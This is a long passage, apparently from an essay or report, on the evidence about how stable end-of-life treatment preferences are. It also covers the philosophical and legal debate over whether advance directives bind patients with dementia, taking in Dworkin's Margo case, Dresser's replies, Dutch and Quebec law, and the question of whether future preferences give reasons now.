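The two reviews conflict less than their headline figures suggest. In 15 of the 25 studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, at most half of the patients changed their wishes, even though a single change was enough to count. Auriemma and colleagues also combined studies that reported the share of people whose preferences were stable with studies that reported the share of preferences that were stable. If every patient answers questions about ten treatments and changes one answer, 90 per cent of preferences are stable but no patient counts as stable.

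The number of interviews also affects how stable wishes appear. Murali and colleagues say that earlier reviews relied on studies with only two assessments a short time apart. In the noise example, 82 per cent of patients with a 10 per cent error rate would count as stable after two interviews, but only 66 per cent after four. The same group could therefore meet a 70 per cent threshold in a study with two interviews and miss it in a study with four.

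The highest rates of change tend to come from studies with many interviews. Malhotra, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients*, questioned patients in Singapore every four months for up to two years. Of the 200 patients they interviewed at least twice, 64 per cent changed the type of care they preferred at least once. If all 200 had completed seven interviews, an error rate of about 14 per cent per interview could have produced that figure without any real change. That rate would have to be higher if some patients had fewer interviews.

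Serious illness is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the reviews. Auriemma and colleagues found that hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable preferences than older people without serious illness. The patients in the newer review were all seriously ill, so on that evidence their preferences should have been more stable than those in the earlier review.

Treatment wishes do not necessarily change much over a long interval either. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that asked older Americans twice, six years apart, whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were dying with severe disability or in severe pain. Eighty-six per cent gave the same answer both times for disability, and 76 per cent did for pain. Those who had first refused treatment were more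 consistent, at 92 and 86 per cent.

The agreement looks high partly because most people refused both times. About 84 per cent of the national sample refused treatment in the disability scenario and 73 per cent in the pain scenario. Together with the published agreement figures, these proportions imply that only about half of the people who had accepted treatment accepted it again six years later. Auriemma and colleagues likewise found that refusals were generally more stable than requests for treatment. Some of this difference arises simply because refusal is the more common answer. If people answered at random, with an 84 per cent chance of refusing each time, 84 per cent of those who had refused would refuse again, but only 16 per cent of those who had accepted would accept again.

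Stability was highest among people who already had an advance directive and whom researchers asked directly whether their wishes had changed. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed members of two Dutch associations for six years. One association campaigns for a self-chosen end of life and the other is for Christian patients. In each round, about 97 or 98 per cent of members who had been through an event such as illness or bereavement said that it had left their end-of-life wishes the same or made them stronger.

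These people had thought about the subject and felt strongly enough to sign a document, so their wishes were probably steadier than most people's. But people's wishes can change without their noticing. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) warns that false memories of one's earlier preferences are surprisingly common. In the Dutch study, between 6 and 10 per cent of the right-to-die members altered a directive or wrote a new one in each 18-month period, while fewer than 2 per cent said that their wishes had changed. Some of the new documents may only have restated old wishes.

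### Broad priorities and specific treatments

Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often patients' goals and specific preferences changed, though one might hope that broad priorities would last longer than views on particular treatments. For example, a woman might change her mind about dialysis several times while always caring most about staying independent. There is little evidence on the subject. Robinson and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of older people, which measured 48 types of preference. Of these, 26 concerned particular treatments and only four concerned general goals of care. Only two studies specifically recruited people over 80.

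In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (2020), Etkind, Lovell and colleagues asked frail people in South London about their priorities up to three times over six months. All had recently needed hospital or urgent care, and their median age was 84. They rated six aims from 0 to 4 and named the most important. At least 80 per cent of people kept their ratings within one point throughout for each of five aims, including comfort and independence, compared with 61 per cent for extending life, the aim most relevant to dialysis.

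When the same people had to name a single most important aim, 82 per cent changed their answer at least once. Much of the contrast with the ratings comes from how the two measures work. A person whose rating moved from 3 to 4 could still count as stable, while someone who valued comfort, independence and family equally had to pick one and might easily pick another next time. Still, people named the same aim at successive interviews about a third of the time, twice as often as they would have by choosing at random among the six.

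Etkind and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the participants in depth. Their preferences usually changed after they became newly aware of their health. Good and bad experiences of care both tended to reinforce existing wishes, so a person who disliked hospital became surer about staying out of it. Some people who expected their preferences to stay the same gave different answers on the questionnaires, and others expected their preferences to change but gave the same answers.

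People's reasons for a choice may last longer than the choice itself. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) asked 52 older Swedes, most of them in good health, to choose the ten statements that would matter most to them at the end of life. Participants chose from 37 printed cards, such as one about being free of pain, and could add their own statements. When they repeated the exercise 5.5 to 12 months later, the median overlap between each person's two lists was 60 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent if they had picked ten of the 37 cards at random. One person's top choice changed from having a teddy bear to being entitled to euthanasia.

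Eneslätt and colleagues concluded that people's reasoning was steadier than their rankings, since someone could choose a different card for much the same reason. They based this on a close reading of 12 people's interviews, and similarity of reasoning is harder to measure than overlap between lists. Still, other evidence suggests that the rankings are noisy. When 25 hospital patients with advanced cancer used an American version of the cards twice within about a day, the median overlap was 70 per cent. If the Swedish participants were similarly inconsistent from day to day, most of the changes in their lists did not come from their values changing over months.

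### Which way wishes move

If people's choices followed the same pattern as their moods, patients would accept more treatment as they grew sicker and got used to being ill. Some findings fit this. The review *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients with several long-term conditions were willing to have resuscitation or continue dialysis in their current health. Fewer wanted such treatments when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. But these answers are about two different situations, so they do not show that anyone who reached the worse one changed their mind.

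Eneslätt and colleagues, however, note that most of the studies in Auriemma's review that examined the direction of change found people wanting less aggressive treatment over time and as illness progressed, though some found otherwise. In Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, 700 of 5,646 older Americans changed whether their living wills asked for limits on treatment within eight years. People whose pain had worsened had 3.77 times the odds of adding such a limit and were less likely to remove one than others were. Adaptation would predict the opposite, although pain may be one of the conditions people adapt to least.

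The protocol for an American palliative care study, *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, goes further and describes patients as far more likely to move from aggressive treatment towards comfort than the other way. In Jabbarian's study of cancer patients, however, 20 switched in the first month, 11 towards comfort and nine towards longer life. Malhotra and colleagues also found movement in both directions among people with heart failure. Patients who had discussed their wishes with the person who would decide for them were more likely to give up a preference for aggressive care. Those who understood their prognosis were less likely to want aggressive care in the first place.

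A stable average across a population is poor evidence that any one person's wishes are stable, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the survey that Skolarus and colleagues used, 27.4 per cent of older Americans accepted treatment in the pain scenario in 2012 and 27.0 per cent in 2018, though about a quarter of those who answered in both years had changed their minds.

Hospital stays provide the best evidence of real but temporary change. Researchers asked 88 people over 65 about four life-sustaining treatments before a hospital stay, about two weeks after they went home, and again several months later. People wanted less treatment soon after the stay than before it, but months later their wishes had almost returned to where they started. The drop was larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments. Random errors would not have shifted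 the whole group's answers in one direction and then back.

Krumholz and colleagues found a similar recovery in the wish for treatment after an admission for severe heart failure. Of 936 patients, 23 per cent said in hospital that they did not want resuscitation, and a substantial proportion of them changed their minds within two months of going home. Doctors correctly judged the hospital wishes of 84 per cent of patients whose preference stayed the same, but of only 68 per cent of those whose preference changed.

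The timing of the woman's refusal of dialysis therefore matters. If she refuses in a hospital bed or within two weeks of going home, there is a fair chance that she will feel differently in a few months. A refusal she has repeated over a year is better evidence of a lasting wish. A pilot study of healthy people, cited by Jabbarian and colleagues, suggests that wishes about dialysis may also be less settled than wishes about resuscitation.

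## Whether an advance directive binds a person who has changed

As long as a patient can make her own decisions, doctors can ask whether she still means what she wrote in her advance directive. Someone with advanced dementia may not understand the question. If she once refused treatment in writing and now seems to enjoy her life, whoever decides for her has to work out whether the refusal still counts.

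### Margo

Andrew Firlik was a medical student when he met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, and he wrote about her in 1991. Carter (2022) retells his account in *Advance Directives*. Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

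The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up Margo's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asked readers to imagine that, before she became ill, she had signed an advance directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Philosophers often add that she now has pneumonia and will die without treatment. The directive is fictional, although *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* (Dale 2021) describes it as real.

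Dale also notes that Firlik left out the early stages of Margo's illness, which may have been confusing and frightening. A healthy woman might refuse treatment partly to avoid that period. By the time Margo has pneumonia, that period is over, so letting her die would not spare her from it.

### Dworkin's argument

Dworkin argues mainly from autonomy, a person's right to make decisions about her own life:

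1. The purpose of the right to autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own values.
2. A person with serious dementia can no longer do this, so the right does not cover her present wishes.
3. While she was competent, she decided how others should treat her in this condition.
4. She did not change her mind while she was still competent.
5. Her earlier decision therefore governs, even if it conflicts with what she wants now.

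Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, describes a rival to the opening premise that he calls the evidentiary view. According to this view, we should respect people's choices because they usually know best what is good for them. If that were the only reason, advance directives would have little authority, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. But we also respect choices that people themselves think are bad for them. Many smokers would rather not smoke, and a patient may give up a treatment he needs so that somebody else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy protects a person's capacity to live by her own sense of character and conviction, not her welfare. On this view, which he calls the integrity view, people keep the right to autonomy even if they use that capacity badly.

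Dworkin means a general capacity to see one's decisions as part of a whole life. A woman who can no longer manage her business may still be able to decide whether to live at home, but that ability is specific to one kind of decision. He thinks a person with mild dementia has the general capacity if her choices are fairly stable and continuous with her earlier life, but that someone whose choices systematically contradict one another lacks it. He adds, more tentatively, that choices radically unlike a person's former values may also show that she has lost it. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it treats the change in Margo's values as evidence that her new values don't count.

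Dworkin defends precedent autonomy, the idea that an earlier decision can outrank a present wish. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he does. If he is still competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, however sure they are that he will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. The man wants blood in both versions and will regret it in both, so his future regret cannot explain the difference. The two versions differ in whether he was able to withdraw his earlier decision when he asked for the blood.

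The example is more convincing for delirium than for dementia. One could say that the deranged man still has his faith, just as a sleeping person still has her beliefs, and that he will soon be able to express it again. But Margo will not return to her earlier outlook. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the view that respect for autonomy requires honouring only desires that a person currently has. On that view, respect for autonomy would not require honouring Margo's old refusal.

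Dworkin also argues from Margo's own good. He distinguishes experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in achieving what one values. A parent's interest in a child's success is critical because it does not depend on the parent feeling anything. To illustrate how such interests can outlast a person's awareness of them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sailor who cared about a beautiful wooden boat. Dworkin would say that preserving the boat after the sailor's death still makes sense for the sailor's sake. Likewise, he thinks that if Margo considered it degrading to live with dementia, letting her die serves her most important interests even though she has forgotten them.

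Dworkin admits that his view has "austere consequences". It implies that a patient's right to autonomy requires doctors to refuse him lifesaving care even when he pleads for it. Dworkin allows that doctors may have other reasons to provide the care, such as the inhumanity of refusing, but he thinks that providing it would violate the patient's autonomy.

He also limits precedent autonomy to decisions a patient actually made about the patient's present circumstances. It isn't enough for a family to say that their father was always active and would have hated living like this. This limit excludes most patients. According to Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, relatively few people have directives at all, and most directives only name someone to make decisions for the patient.

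### Dresser's replies

The law professor Rebecca Dresser answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

One of her reasons is that people write directives with poor information. Doctors normally expect a patient who refuses treatment to understand what life would be like with and without it. A healthy person cannot easily understand this about a future with dementia. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, cites research on mistaken forecasts about disability. She adds that medical experts and caregivers often see people with dementia adapt to lives very different from the ones they used to value.

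The research on disability is only indirect evidence about dementia, though. The studies of dialysis and colostomy patients relied on people rating their own lives, which someone with advanced dementia may be unable to do. Observers can see whether she smiles or resists care, but they may miss distress she cannot express.

A further difficulty is that Margo may have refused treatment for some reason other than expecting to be unhappy. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, considers a version in which Margo thought life worth living only if she was aware of herself and could make plans. Bae would read her directive as an instruction to withhold treatment if dementia takes those abilities away. Her carers should then check whether she has lost them. If she has, her happiness is irrelevant, because her refusal never depended on it.

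Dresser's point about information is therefore strong against a refusal based on a prediction that the person will be miserable, but much weaker against one based on a view of what makes life worthwhile. Many directives don't give reasons, so a doctor may not be able to tell which kind of refusal she is reading.

Dale objects that people make decisions all the time without knowing how they will turn out, and that it would be paternalistic to override Margo's decision for that reason. But people who marry or change careers can usually reconsider as they learn more. Under Dworkin's argument, Margo loses the power to reconsider around the time she finds out what dementia is like.

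Dresser's other reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to her 1986 article, is that the patient has interests now. She argues that a decision can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. The example of the sailor's boat is the kind of answer Dworkin would give, but preserving a boat does not require anyone's death. Even if Margo's old interest in avoiding dementia survives, it must be weighed against her interest in staying alive. Dresser also doubts that the two kinds of interest are so separate. According to Carter, Dresser thinks that many people take life one day at a time and do not sharply divide their important projects from what they enjoy.

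Deciding by a patient's present interests requires a way to measure them. Dresser (2004) describes a test that the New Jersey Supreme Court set out in *In re Conroy* (1985) for patients who left no trustworthy evidence of their wishes. Under this test, doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment only if the burdens of the patient's life clearly outweigh its benefits and severe, unavoidable pain would make treatment inhumane. One judge complained that this made pain the only thing that mattered. Others would ask what a reasonable person would want in the patient's position, which allows for dignity and privacy. Dresser worries that this standard could let doctors leave a contented patient untreated because other people find her life humiliating.

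She uses examples to suggest limits. A family should probably not be able to refuse oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships. Major surgery or chemotherapy for a patient with moderate dementia is a much closer case, because she may not understand why she is in discomfort. Many people accept a refusal of tube feeding for a patient who is barely conscious. On this approach, Margo would very likely get her antibiotics, while a patient with the same directive and far more advanced dementia might not be given a feeding tube.

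Counting only present concerns has a drawback in less dramatic cases. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Mr Amato, a man with Alzheimer's who is reasonably content in a care home but walks around half-undressed and has little privacy. He does not mind, so the staff leave things as they are. His children are upset because he used to think propriety and privacy essential to living with dignity. It seems reasonable for them to ask the staff to keep him dressed for his own sake, although Dresser (1986) called it "nonsense" to claim that such matters affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

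Franklin-Hall proposes that a person has given up a value only if he can still understand what he used to value and why. If Mr Amato can't, his old concern for privacy is still his, alongside whatever he cares about now. Franklin-Hall does not claim to settle cases of life and death this way, but the proposal allows others to weigh old values against new ones. Mr Amato loses almost nothing by being kept dressed, whereas Margo would lose everything she now enjoys if others followed her directive.

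### Whether the later patient is a different person

Dresser also raised a more radical objection in 1986. According to one influential theory, a person continues to exist only while her memories, personality and other mental features remain continuous enough. If dementia destroys that continuity, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. Her directive would then allow one person to order the death of another. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

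The theory has strange implications outside medicine. If the cheerful Margo is a new person, it is unclear why she should own the earlier Margo's house, or why the earlier Margo's children should visit her as their mother. Dale observes that we still regard children as the same individuals even though they change enormously between infancy and adolescence. A defender could reply that a child changes gradually, with each year closely connected to the next, but dementia is usually gradual too.

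Some philosophers think the directive could still apply even if the later patient is a new individual. They use "person" in a technical sense, for a being with capacities such as rationality and self-awareness. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1990 that nobody may take over the affairs of another person. But if the patient has lost those capacities, they thought, the earlier person has something like a property right over what happens to the patient, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this controversial when the patient is conscious, and a conscious patient, unlike a corpse, may have enjoyment to lose.

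Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual may survive dementia but argues that the special concern people have for their own past and future should weaken as the psychological connections weaken. The earlier and later Margo would then have little of that concern for each other, and their interests would conflict much as two individuals' interests do. McMahan still favours the earlier Margo, because her interests belong to the longer, more unified part of the life and because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on.

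The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, disagrees with how he weighs these interests. She argues that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while the present patient's survival is at stake. Her argument is even stronger if the earlier wish to die was weak, for example if the patient mainly wanted to avoid complicating relationships with relatives she cared little about.

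McMahan and Jaworska can disagree about this without deciding whether Margo is a new individual, which is a reason not to rest the case against directives on personal identity. Another reason is that the identity objection doesn't apply to the many patients who lose a value that was once important to them but keep so much of their memory and personality that hardly anyone would call them different people.

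### Patients who still have values

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) argues that Dworkin underestimates many people with Alzheimer's, who can still form critical interests and still have the capacity for autonomy. In her view, Dworkin confuses the ability to hold values with the ability to work out how to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of the disease may forget where she is and what she has just agreed to, yet still believe that family matters and that helping others is good. Her need for help in acting on those convictions does not entitle others to replace them with the ones she had ten years ago.

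Jaworska separates valuing something from merely wanting it. According to Carter's summary, people who value something believe they are right to value it, their self-respect depends partly on it, and its importance to them does not depend on what they will experience. Suppose a man with Alzheimer's wants to help the other residents set the table. He values helping if he is ashamed when he does it badly and would not be satisfied by falsely believing he had helped. If he just likes handling the cutlery, he merely wants to do it.

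By this test it isn't obvious that Margo values anything. Firlik's description shows that she was content and had a routine, but she may have painted simply because she liked it. In later work, Jaworska proposes a less demanding test, under which a patient's present outlook has authority if she can still care about something, meaning that she has a strong and lasting emotional attachment to it. Seana Shiffrin requires even less. She thinks that people who can make choices and control their experiences have a kind of autonomy that deserves protection. Margo would clearly pass that test, though a defender of Dworkin can reply that choosing a paintbrush is less important than living by one's convictions.

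Carter constructs a reply to Jaworska on Dworkin's behalf. Someone who takes a powerful hallucinogen may express values that sharply conflict with her character, and nobody should hold her to them afterwards. Dementia also alters the mind, so perhaps the values it produces are not really the patient's own. Carter rejects this reply because it relies on too rigid an idea of character. People change through illness, grief and growing up, and a white supremacist who abandons his ideology has not lost something worth protecting. Dworkin could say that such changes are part of a coherent life story, but if any change that can be explained counts as part of the story, then Margo's change counts too.

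Carter would replace the test of coherence by asking whether a person who reflected on a preference would feel deeply alienated from it. Margo can't reflect like this, so the decision-maker has to do it for her, starting from her present settled disposition. Carter concludes that she would stand by her contentment and disown the directive. This conclusion depends heavily on how one imagines the reflection. Giving Margo back the ability to reflect removes one effect of her dementia, and if she could think about her life as a whole, she might object to it again. Carter replies that nothing in her present behaviour suggests such a concern.

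Carter's method is more useful when a directive gives reasons. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation only because she did not want to live with dementia. Carter would consider overruling the refusal, since Margo no longer seems to mind living with dementia. But if she had also written that resuscitation is violent, is unlikely to work on a frail person and would deny her a peaceful death, Carter would follow the refusal, because nothing suggests that Margo has become more willing to suffer broken ribs for a small chance of survival. Bae also looks to the reasons behind a directive, but asks whether the facts meet the conditions the earlier Margo set, while Carter asks whether the present Margo still holds the values behind those conditions. They therefore reach opposite verdicts on Margo's pneumonia.

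Jaworska's position faces a problem that does not depend on Dworkin's idea of character. Franklin-Hall's example is Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and joyfully gives family heirlooms to neighbours, although keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. She clearly still cares about making people happy. On Jaworska's view, that alone gives her present outlook exclusive authority over what is good for her, so her former wish for the heirlooms counts for nothing. If she later stopped caring about anything, her former values would count again, and it is hard to see why they should go from irrelevant to decisive. Jaworska's argument does strongly support a more modest claim, that a patient's remaining values count even if she needs help to act on them.

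### Dementia as an experience one cannot judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people cannot properly imagine it before they have it and it changes what they care about. Walsh applies this idea to dementia in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*. Walsh describes a real woman, called Mrs Black, who was diagnosed with dementia at 85. She could no longer recall her relatives' names and faces, but her nurses found her exceptionally happy, and she took great pleasure in her daily activities. Then she developed a serious bacterial infection.

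This point goes further than Dresser's complaint about poor information, because better leaflets and visits to care homes would not solve the problem. A healthy person could learn every fact about Mrs Black's days and still not know what living them with Mrs Black's mind would be like. She also could not judge those days by the values she would have by then. If so, the healthy person is badly placed to decide that such a life is not worth living.

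However, people make many binding medical choices about conditions they have never experienced. Dworkin gives the example of a patient who would rather die soon than have his legs amputated. He has never lived without legs and might come to care about different things if he did, but doctors still let him refuse the operation. So people do not lose the authority to refuse a condition just because they cannot imagine it. Margo's case differs because somebody is already living with the condition and appears to be glad of her life. Dresser's point about present interests concerns that person, and it would be just as strong if dementia were easy to imagine.

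*Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* (2020), a reply to Walsh, disputes how Walsh interprets and applies both Dworkin and Paul. It also considers what Walsh's proposal would mean for people facing dementia. They would have reason to worry, since a woman who dreads dementia because it will change her could not rely on a directive that lapsed once she had changed.

### Patients who can still decide for themselves

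A patient who keeps her mental capacity can change her mind, and doctors must normally follow her new decision. If the woman who refused dialysis in writing later asks for it, and understands what she is asking for, they should follow her request. She doesn't have to show that her new wish fits her character. Dworkin agrees. He thinks giving in to temptation can still be an exercise of autonomy, and he calls it a serious mistake to confuse failing to live by one's convictions with losing the ability to do so.

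Capacity in this sense depends on the decision. Someone in the early stages of dementia may be unable to understand a complicated investment but able to understand that she has an infection and that tablets would probably cure it. If she asks for the tablets, nobody should use an old directive to question her capacity. Otherwise every change of mind could count as evidence of incompetence, and nobody could withdraw a directive.

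Self-binding directives in psychiatry are a harder case. In these, a person asks others to override a refusal she expects to make during a later episode of illness. They are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In 1982 Dresser published a legal and policy analysis of one form, the voluntary commitment contract. Dutch mental health law now provides for self-binding declarations.

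Suppose a woman has bipolar disorder, with long stable periods between manic episodes. She knows that during them she stops sleeping, spends her savings and refuses medication. While she is well, she asks her doctors to admit her to hospital at the first signs of another manic episode, even if she objects at the time.

If the patient with mania has lost capacity by the time she objects, she is like the deranged Jehovah's Witness, and following her directive respects a decision she was not competent to withdraw. The case for following it is also stronger than it is for Margo. The patient has been through mania before, so Dresser's objection about poor information mostly does not apply, and she will probably recover and be able to tell the doctors whether they did the right thing.

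Early admission would do the most good while she still has capacity, which is when her present refusal ordinarily prevails. Her doctors might answer that she thanked them after each of her last three admissions and will thank them again. But Dworkin would give blood to the competent Jehovah's Witness who asks for it, despite being confident that the man would be appalled the next day. If predicted regret is not enough to override a competent request, it is not obvious that predicted gratitude is enough to override a competent refusal.

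The woman's own earlier instruction is evidence beyond the prediction, and a hospital stay is less final than death. Both are reasons to give a self-binding directive some weight even against a refusal made with capacity, though not to treat it as an ordinary consent form. Doctors can also misread the signs. A woman who is sleeping little and has decided to leave her job may be becoming manic, but she may have other reasons for leaving.

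Carter discusses a similar arrangement in which an alcoholic gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and asks her not to return it. Carter thinks the man's later craving is not an authentic preference if he would reject it once it had passed. But if he would truly disown his plan to stop drinking when the craving comes, Carter concludes that the plan is not yet a settled part of his character. When a condition recurs, a person may reject in each state what they wanted in the other, so which wishes count as authentic depends on the state in which one trusts the person to reflect.

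A person's history can help decide whether a directive should bind them. Dworkin denies that dementia patients regain autonomy in lucid periods if their wishes differ greatly from one period to the next, because he thinks autonomy requires the ability to give structure to a continuing life. A woman with bipolar disorder who has made the same request after recovering from each of several episodes has a much stronger case for having it honored. A request she made only once, soon after a frightening admission, might not last.

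### Dutch and Quebec law

Dutch courts have had to decide how far an earlier request can justify ending the life of someone with dementia. The Dutch euthanasia act allows a doctor to act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor performed euthanasia on a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's who had made such a request. Its wording was unclear because she had written that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said she did not. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she moved during the procedure, her family held her down.

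A court in The Hague cleared the doctor of criminal wrongdoing in 2019, while a medical disciplinary board gave her a warning. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court left the criminal outcome in place and annulled the warning. It held that doctors may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if they also meet the law's other conditions, which include unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. They may interpret the request according to what the patient meant rather than its literal wording. They must also watch for words or behaviour suggesting that the situation is not the one the patient had in mind.

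The rulings give an earlier decision considerable authority, but less than Dworkin would. A patient as contented as Margo would not meet the requirement of unbearable suffering, whatever she had written. Her imagined directive also refuses treatment, which the law commonly distinguishes from asking a doctor for a lethal injection. Dresser (2018) opposes authorising decisions to end the lives of people with dementia when nothing clearly threatens their present well-being, so a suffering requirement addresses part of her concern. How well it does so depends on how reliably doctors can recognise suffering in someone who cannot describe it.

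Quebec began accepting advance requests for medical aid in dying on 30 October 2024. The person must already have been diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity, and must make the request while she still has capacity. With a professional's help, she describes the symptoms that should later lead doctors to act on the request. Once she has lost capacity, doctors must find that she has those symptoms and is suffering unbearably. If she then refuses the procedure, they must respect her refusal.

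Healthy people cannot make such a request in Quebec. This partly answers Dresser's worry about information, because someone who has had a diagnosis for a year knows more about the illness than someone who only fears it. Even the diagnosed person, though, does not know what the later stages will be like. The rule on refusals gives a patient without capacity a power that Dworkin would deny her. If the Dutch woman had been in Quebec, her statements that she did not want to die would have been a serious obstacle, although doctors would still have had to judge whether pulling away from a needle was a refusal or a reflex.

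The Quebec scheme began without a matching change in federal law. Canada's Criminal Code generally required patients to consent immediately before the procedure. It made an exception for people who had lost capacity only if their natural death was reasonably foreseeable and they had already agreed on a date. Quebec's prosecution service instructed its prosecutors not to pursue doctors who followed the provincial rules. Doctors acting on an advance request therefore relied on prosecutors' restraint, which protected them less than an amendment to the Code would have.

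## Whether a future preference gives a reason now

Suppose a woman considering dialysis can still decide for herself. She does not want it today, but she accepts that in two years she would probably prefer life on dialysis to the alternatives. It is not obvious that a preference she doesn't have yet gives her any reason to start treatment now.

A future preference could matter indirectly. If a patient considering dialysis already wants her later self to be content, a forecast that the treatment will leave her content bears on a desire she has now. A forecast that she will approve of it may also be evidence that she has misjudged it. Philosophers disagree about whether her future preference still gives her a reason now if she knows the facts, expects her values to change and feels no special concern for the person she will become.

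### Reasons that hold at every time

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that if someone will have a reason to do something, she already has a reason to prepare for it. Suppose a man will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. He has a reason to take lessons today, even if speaking Italian doesn't interest him yet.

Nagel argued that a traveller's reason to take language lessons can't come from a present desire for the trip to go well. If only present desires gave reasons, a man without that desire would have no reason to take lessons, even if he knew he would soon need the language. He might even have a good reason to throw away a phrasebook today that he will have a good reason to want next month. Nagel attributed the mistake to a failure to see the present as one time among others in a single life. His view is a form of temporal neutrality,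 the view that when something happens in a life does not matter in itself.

The man going to Rome does not expect his values to change. Nagel also considered a young man who values risk and strong emotion but expects to value security and status at thirty-five. If he thinks those later values are worthless, he can deny that they will give him reasons even when he holds them. Nagel's principle makes future reasons count now, but it does not determine which future preferences create reasons. The woman could accept the principle and still refuse dialysis if she thinks she would come to like it only by giving up something that matters.

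### Present aims and separate selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined a rival view called the present-aim theory. In its simplest version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she has now. Another version counts only the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. That version would give the woman a reason to correct a mistaken forecast about dialysis, but neither would give her a reason to act on a later wish that she does not care about now.

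Parfit used the present-aim theory to attack the self-interest theory, on which each person should do what is best for her own life as a whole. The self-interest theory gives the woman's later desires full weight and a stranger's desires none. If she asks why the stranger's desires give her no reason, its defender will say that they are not hers. But she can reply that her later desires are not hers now. Anyone who thinks that reasons depend on who has a desire needs to explain why they don't also depend on when that person has it.

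The self-interest theorist can answer that the woman will live through her own later years but never the stranger's life. Parfit did not think this was decisive. He argued that psychological connections such as shared memories are what matter in survival, rather than identity itself. McMahan's argument about dementia also relies on these connections. They usually weaken over the years, so they may not support equal concern for every part of a life.

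The present-aim theory has trouble with people who are indifferent to their own future suffering. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit imagined someone who does not care about agony he will experience later, but who still seems to have a reason to avoid it. Parfit charges that desire-based theories of reasons cannot explain why future reasons have authority now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons sometimes do have authority in present deliberation. Some defenders of desire-based theories still treat current desires as the only fundamental source of reasons.

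But agony is an unusually favourable case for Parfit. The man will hate it when it comes, whatever his convictions are by then, and it would be bad for him on almost any view of welfare. The fact that he should avoid it does not show that he should also defer to the political opinions he will hold at sixty.

On the time-slice view Brian Hedden defends in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), what it is rational for someone to think or do now depends only on her present state of mind. Her beliefs about what she thinks at other times play the same role as her beliefs about what other people think. One of Hedden's arguments uses a thought experiment in which a machine destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy in each of two places. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. Hedden thinks we can say what it is rational for the copies to believe without settling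 that question, and concludes that rationality should not depend on personal identity over time.

One objection to the time-slice view is that a person whose selves at different times ignore each other can lose out by her own standards. Suppose the woman pays £100 to give up her place at a clinic, changes her mind a week later and pays £100 to get it back. She ends up with the same place and £200 less. Hedden can reply that two people with conflicting aims may also waste money without either being irrational. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, agrees that leaving oneself open to such losses is not in itself irrational. The time-slice view also allows the woman to care a great deal about her later self, since it holds only that rationality does not require her to agree with that self.

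### If future desires count, why not abandoned ones?

If future desires count now because time makes no difference, desires that a person has given up should count too. This seems to be a problem for temporal neutrality, because most people think such desires give them no reason to act. Parfit, who had once wanted above all to be a poet, asked whether that desire still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago.

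One reply is that nobody can do anything about the past, but people can still do what they used to want, as Parfit could have by writing poems. Another is that people usually abandon desires for good reasons, so the later judgement is wiser. This makes the quality of the judgement matter rather than its date, and it doesn't support a later preference that comes from worse judgement. A third is that the later self will feel satisfaction, which the earlier self no longer can, but then the reason comes from the future feeling rather than the future preference. Each of these replies therefore gives up the idea that future preferences count simply because the person will have them.

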